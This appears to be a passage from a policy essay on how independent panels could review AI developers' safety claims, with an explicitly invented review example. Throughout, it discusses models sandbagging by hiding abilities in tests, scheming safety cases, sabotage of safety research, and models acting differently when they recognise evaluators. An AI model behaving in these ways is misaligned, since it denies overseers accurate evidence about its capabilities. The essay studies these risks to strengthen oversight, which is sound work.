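Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other OpenAI employees from telling METR that they disagree with a safety claim, because they don't know whether they could be fired for it. The NRC gives its staff formal ways to dissent, and the engineer who objected to its rules on cracked steam generator tubes got a hearing from the ACRS. An AI developer could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with its reviewer, before a review starts, on what employees may discuss and with whom. If the developer then fired someone for talking to the reviewer, both sides could check the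 firing against the same rules.

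## Reviewing one AI developer's safety claim, step by step

Before a review starts, an AI developer and its reviewers can agree on which employees may talk to whom, how the reviewers will rate evidence, when they will vote and where they will print a dissent. The IPCC, the National Academies and the ACRS have rules for the last three, but those rules work under conditions that AI review only partly meets.

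### What the older methods need

Panels agree more easily when everyone can read the same evidence, but an AI developer owns much of the evidence about its own model. Even an unredacted report can rest on material that outsiders never see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey.

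A panel also needs the system to stay the same during the review, but a developer can change a model's tools, instructions or filters in an afternoon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of AI companies and warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Elicitation works best when someone can later check the answers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that many AI risks have no precedent, so early estimates must rely heavily on experts. A panel can score those experts only on precise questions about the next few months.

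Independent experts are scarce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early "external" audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto bad results. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, called embedding auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Reviewers should therefore interview staff at length but probably not share an office with them.

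Legal standing gives a panel a right to evidence and perhaps to an answer from the developer. In September 2026 California created a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems, and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to undergo assessment by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department every six months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

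| Method | Conditions AI review meets | Conditions it lacks | Useful adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus wording | Some independent experts | Fully shared evidence; a stable system | Name the model version and date; list disputed points separately |
| Confidence ratings | Some shared evidence | A large independent literature | Rate evidence and agreement for each sub-claim |
| Elicitation | Outcomes for near-term questions | Outcomes for catastrophes | Ask only exact questions; print every answer |
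| Minority statements | Some independent experts | A secure right to publish | Put that right in the contract; print the majority's answer |
| Voting committee | Some independent experts | Firm legal standing; a stable system | Print the vote count; say when the verdict expires |

Elicitation needs the most care when applied to AI safety review. Minority statements are the easiest to apply, because a dissenter can explain a doubt even if the evidence is thin and nobody can yet check who is right.

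### How small doubts add up

A reviewer who is fairly sure of each step in a safety case may still have little reason to trust its conclusion, because the doubts accumulate over many steps. Barrett, Fox and colleagues worked out how quickly this happens in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

They used part of a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The template argues that if a new type of AI-assisted attack appeared, the company would take the model offline within seven days. It allows one day to notice the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The argument also needs four assumptions that connect these three claims to their evidence and to the conclusion, so seven things have to be true. If they are independent, then

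confidence in the conclusion = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

where each p is the probability that one of the seven is true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer needs about 99.3% confidence in every part. When Barrett and colleagues tried lower figures for illustration, including a 60% chance of noticing an attack within a day, confidence in the conclusion fell to about 20%.

A second method adds up the doubts instead:

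chance that at least one part is false ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)

This limit holds even if the parts are related, but it can be very pessimistic. With the same illustrative figures, the doubts added up to more than 100%, so the method gave no confidence.

Both methods penalise thoroughness, since a developer that splits one vague step into five clear ones adds four more places for doubt. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found credible numbers hard to obtain, although trying to estimate them can improve a safety case. A panel should therefore use only a few sub-claims and treat the total as a rough check.

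They also tried replacing human experts with 50 copies of an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which played roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 yes-or-no questions, this simulated panel was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus. But all 50 copies could share the same mistakes. When the researchers asked about eight possible flaws in the cyberattack safety case, ten runs gave similar answers, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that the answers are right.

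### An invented claim and its parts

The case that follows is invented, including the company, the panel and all their numbers.

A developer wants to use a new model throughout its research department. It claims that automating research with the model carries a very low risk of catastrophe. A regulator gives a seven-person panel four weeks to review the claim. No panel member has a current financial tie to an AI developer. Specialists with such ties disclose them and answer the panel's questions in writing.

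In its statement of task, the regulator asks whether there is at most a 10% chance that the developer's argument will fail in the next six months. The argument would fail if the company no longer had a good reason to call the risk very low, even if no catastrophe occurred.

The panel splits the claim into four sub-claims:

- **Ability:** working alone, the model can complete fewer than 10% of research projects that would take a skilled person a month.
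- **Speed:** with people still in charge, the model won't double the company's fastest earlier rate of progress.
- **Full effort:** the model wasn't holding back in the tests.
- **Outside defences:** if research did speed up suddenly, governments and other companies would have time to respond.

The speed sub-claim is there because METR criticised Anthropic for considering only full automation. The panel separates ability from full effort because a model can score low either because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying its best. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) advises that any argument from a model's lack of ability must allow for the model deliberately doing badly, and for extra training or tools that would make it more capable.

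### Rating the evidence for each part

The panel rates evidence and agreement separately, as IPCC authors do before they choose a confidence level, and doesn't merge them.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Evidence | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model completed 6 of 200 projects it had never seen | Robust | High |
| Speed | Progress is 1.4 times the fastest earlier rate | Medium | High |
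| Full effort | Two weeks of extra training raised the success rate from 3% to 4% | Limited | Low |
| Outside defences | Two rehearsals with government officials | Limited | Medium |

The ability result is strong. If the model could complete 10% of such projects, it would complete six or fewer in a test of 200 only about once in 6,750 such tests. That calculation assumes the model was trying, so the result depends on the full-effort sub-claim.

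A real review found a similar gap between test results and the claim they were meant to support. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's public argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth of top humans in real use.

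It is hard to test whether a model is giving full effort, partly because researchers have few known cases to learn from. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests in which models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and could sabotage safety work. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, which is mildly reassuring. But the lack of confirmed cases made their automatic grader difficult to tune, so they had to rely on people reading the transcripts.

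### Asking for probabilities only where the question is exact

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tested how well experts can quantify AI risk. They built nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage. For one model, about ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, they approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated how much AI would change each factor, discussed their answers online and then estimated again.

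The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the experts considered more capable AI. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

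The invented panel therefore asks for probabilities on only three questions, each with an answer that someone could check within six months:

- On 200 new projects of the same kind, with the same tools, will the model complete at least 10%?
- On an agreed index, will the company's rate of progress reach twice its fastest earlier rate?
- If three outside teams each spend eight weeks trying to draw out hidden ability, will any of them get the model to complete at least 10%?

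Panel members don't estimate the chance that outside defences would work in time, because they would imagine different emergencies. They also don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Members write down their answers privately, discuss them and then revise them privately. The table gives each member's final probability, in per cent, that a sub-claim is false.

| Sub-claim | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median | Mean |
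|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Full effort | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 40 | 3 | 12 |
| **Total doubt** | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 38 | 50 | 8 | 18 |

The median total is below the regulator's limit of 10% and the mean is above it, so the panel prints all seven answers.

Members B and F both began by thinking there was a one-in-three chance that the model was hiding substantial ability. They also agree that the two weeks of extra training would have made little difference 95% of the time if there was nothing to find. But B thinks the training would have missed a hidden ability only 6% of the time, and F thinks it would have missed one 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hidden ability are now

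B: 0.5 × (0.06 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.03, or a probability of about 3%

F: 0.5 × (0.80 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.42, or a probability of about 30%

They have the same data and the same starting point, and differ tenfold because they disagree about the method.

### The vote and the dissent

Each member votes on whether their own total doubt is at most 10%, and the developer wins five to two. If the full-effort sub-claim were settled in the developer's favour, every member's total would be 10% or less and the vote would be unanimous. If instead two of the five members who voted for the developer raised their doubt about full effort to 7%, the developer would lose four to three.

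The panel's published finding gives the vote and the reason for the split:

"Five of the seven members put the chance that the developer's argument will fail within six months at 10% or less. The other two put it at 38% and 50%. The estimates differ because members disagree about whether two more weeks of training would have revealed a hidden ability."

Members F and G sign a one-page dissent. They accept the test results and the ratings, and object only to the weight the majority gives the extra training. The majority relies on earlier experiments in which the same training exposed 17 of 18 abilities that researchers had hidden in models. F and G reply that researchers planted those abilities in a simple way, and that a model that had learned on its own to hold back might be much harder to expose. They would change their votes if the eight-week exercise found nothing.

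On the next page, the majority concedes that planted abilities may be easier to find, but points out that F and G have no experiments to support their figure of 80%. The majority adds that the model failed many projects at routine early steps, where holding back would have gained it little. F and G have the better argument about what the experiments prove, while the majority has more evidence. Both sides usefully agree that the eight-week exercise should go ahead.

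### Redactions and reasons to reopen the review

The developer redacts two passages about how it uses the model to speed up research. The panel says publicly that both passages concern the speed sub-claim and that all seven members read them. It adds that if members had seen only the public evidence, each one's doubt about the speed sub-claim would have been one percentage point higher and no vote would have changed.

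That takes one sentence and shows readers how far they have to trust the panel. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly recommend that developers disclose that withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes over redaction. They would also let auditors count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

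Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on, and to lose their force automatically when one stops being true. The invented panel will reopen its review if:

- an outside team gets the model to complete at least 10% of the projects;
- the company's progress reaches 1.8 times its fastest earlier rate;
- the company retrains the model or gives it tools that were not part of the tests; or
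- a redacted passage turns out to be wrong.

The verdict expires after six months in any case. The trigger for speed is set below two so the panel has time to act before the sub-claim fails.

### Who has to prove the case

The panel's finding doesn't determine whether the company should use the model. The regulator's 10% limit already contains a judgement about which mistake would be worse. Relying on the argument makes sense if

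doubt × harm of wrongly relying on it < (1 − doubt) × cost of wrongly rejecting it

A 10% limit suits someone who thinks wrongly relying on the argument would be nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Someone who thinks it would be 99 times as bad should set the limit at 1%, and at that limit no panel member would vote for the developer. The seven members have no special expertise in choosing between these limits.

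Someone also has to decide who must persuade whom, because the same scientific finding can lead to different outcomes. If the law presumes that a new model is unsafe and the developer has to convince at least six of the seven members, the company must wait for the eight-week exercise. If the law presumes that the model is safe and objectors have to convince four members that the argument will probably fail, the company can start using the model immediately.

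A regulator could also let staff use the model under close supervision while the outside teams do their work. If there is no regulator, the developer makes the decision itself. It should publish its limit and voting rule before it sees the panel's estimates, because otherwise it can choose whichever rule gives the answer it wants.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues avoided numbers in their main findings because they considered the probabilities they would need highly subjective and because the pieces of evidence overlapped. Instead, they sorted the evidence into five categories, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation".

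This is a serious objection, and the invented case supports it. The verdict would change if two members moved from about 3% to 7%, and nobody can estimate a hidden ability that accurately. But without numbers, readers wouldn't know how easily the verdict could change. The panel should print whole percentages, show the full range of estimates and say how small a change would reverse the vote. If the experts can't say what would count as a right answer, the panel should use words instead of numbers.

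### Does a published dissent invite delay or selective quotation?

Either side could quote the report selectively, as with dissents in National Academies reports. Selective quotes are easier to correct if the panel puts the vote, both groups' figures and the reason for the split in one short passage.

Delay is easier to control. The ACRS gives its members a few days to submit comments. An AI panel could do the same and publish on schedule even if the dissent wasn't ready. F and G can't block the verdict, so they gain nothing by writing slowly. The eight-week exercise could delay the model's use only if the decision-maker chooses to wait for it.

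### Is review too slow for model releases?

Reviewing DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months for a single round of comments, with little help from the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues left open whether a faster version would work. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, so that readers know how much to trust a quick one. They haven't tested the scheme as a whole, and they call their costs loose estimates.

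| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
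| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

They recommend the first level for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

The invented review is close to the first level. It takes 110 person-days if each member works ten days and two full-time staff work all four weeks. Starting a review early matters more than finishing it quickly. If a company releases a model every three months and a four-week review starts on release day, each model goes without a verdict for nearly a third of the time before the next release. If the review starts four weeks earlier, the verdict is ready on release day, as long as the company doesn't change the model in the meantime.

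A standing panel could also reuse its test projects and its work on methods, much as the ACRS now concentrates on a reactor's new features. Even with these measures, a four-week review would not be as good as a six-month one. If the company can't wait, the panel should say which sub-claims it had no time to check.

### Can a panel judge methods that the field disputes?

This is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors of advanced AI have no universally accepted, detailed criteria. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement about the key risks.

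Models are also getting harder to test. Krywko describes how Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer apparent AI-lab employees more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models' reasoning no longer shows this.

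But a panel can find many faults without an agreed standard. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues looked for counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, with no stealth involved. Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because it falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. One good counterexample is enough to damage the assumption, and the researchers didn't need to agree on how to test AI to find it.

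A panel can also check how much of an argument depends on a disputed method. In the invented case, only the full-effort sub-claim depends directly on whether extra training reveals hidden abilities, so the panel can isolate the dispute and name an experiment that would help settle it. If all the sub-claims depended on that method, seven votes would add little, and the panel should report that it can't judge the claim. The decision-maker would then apply whatever rule it has for unproven cases.
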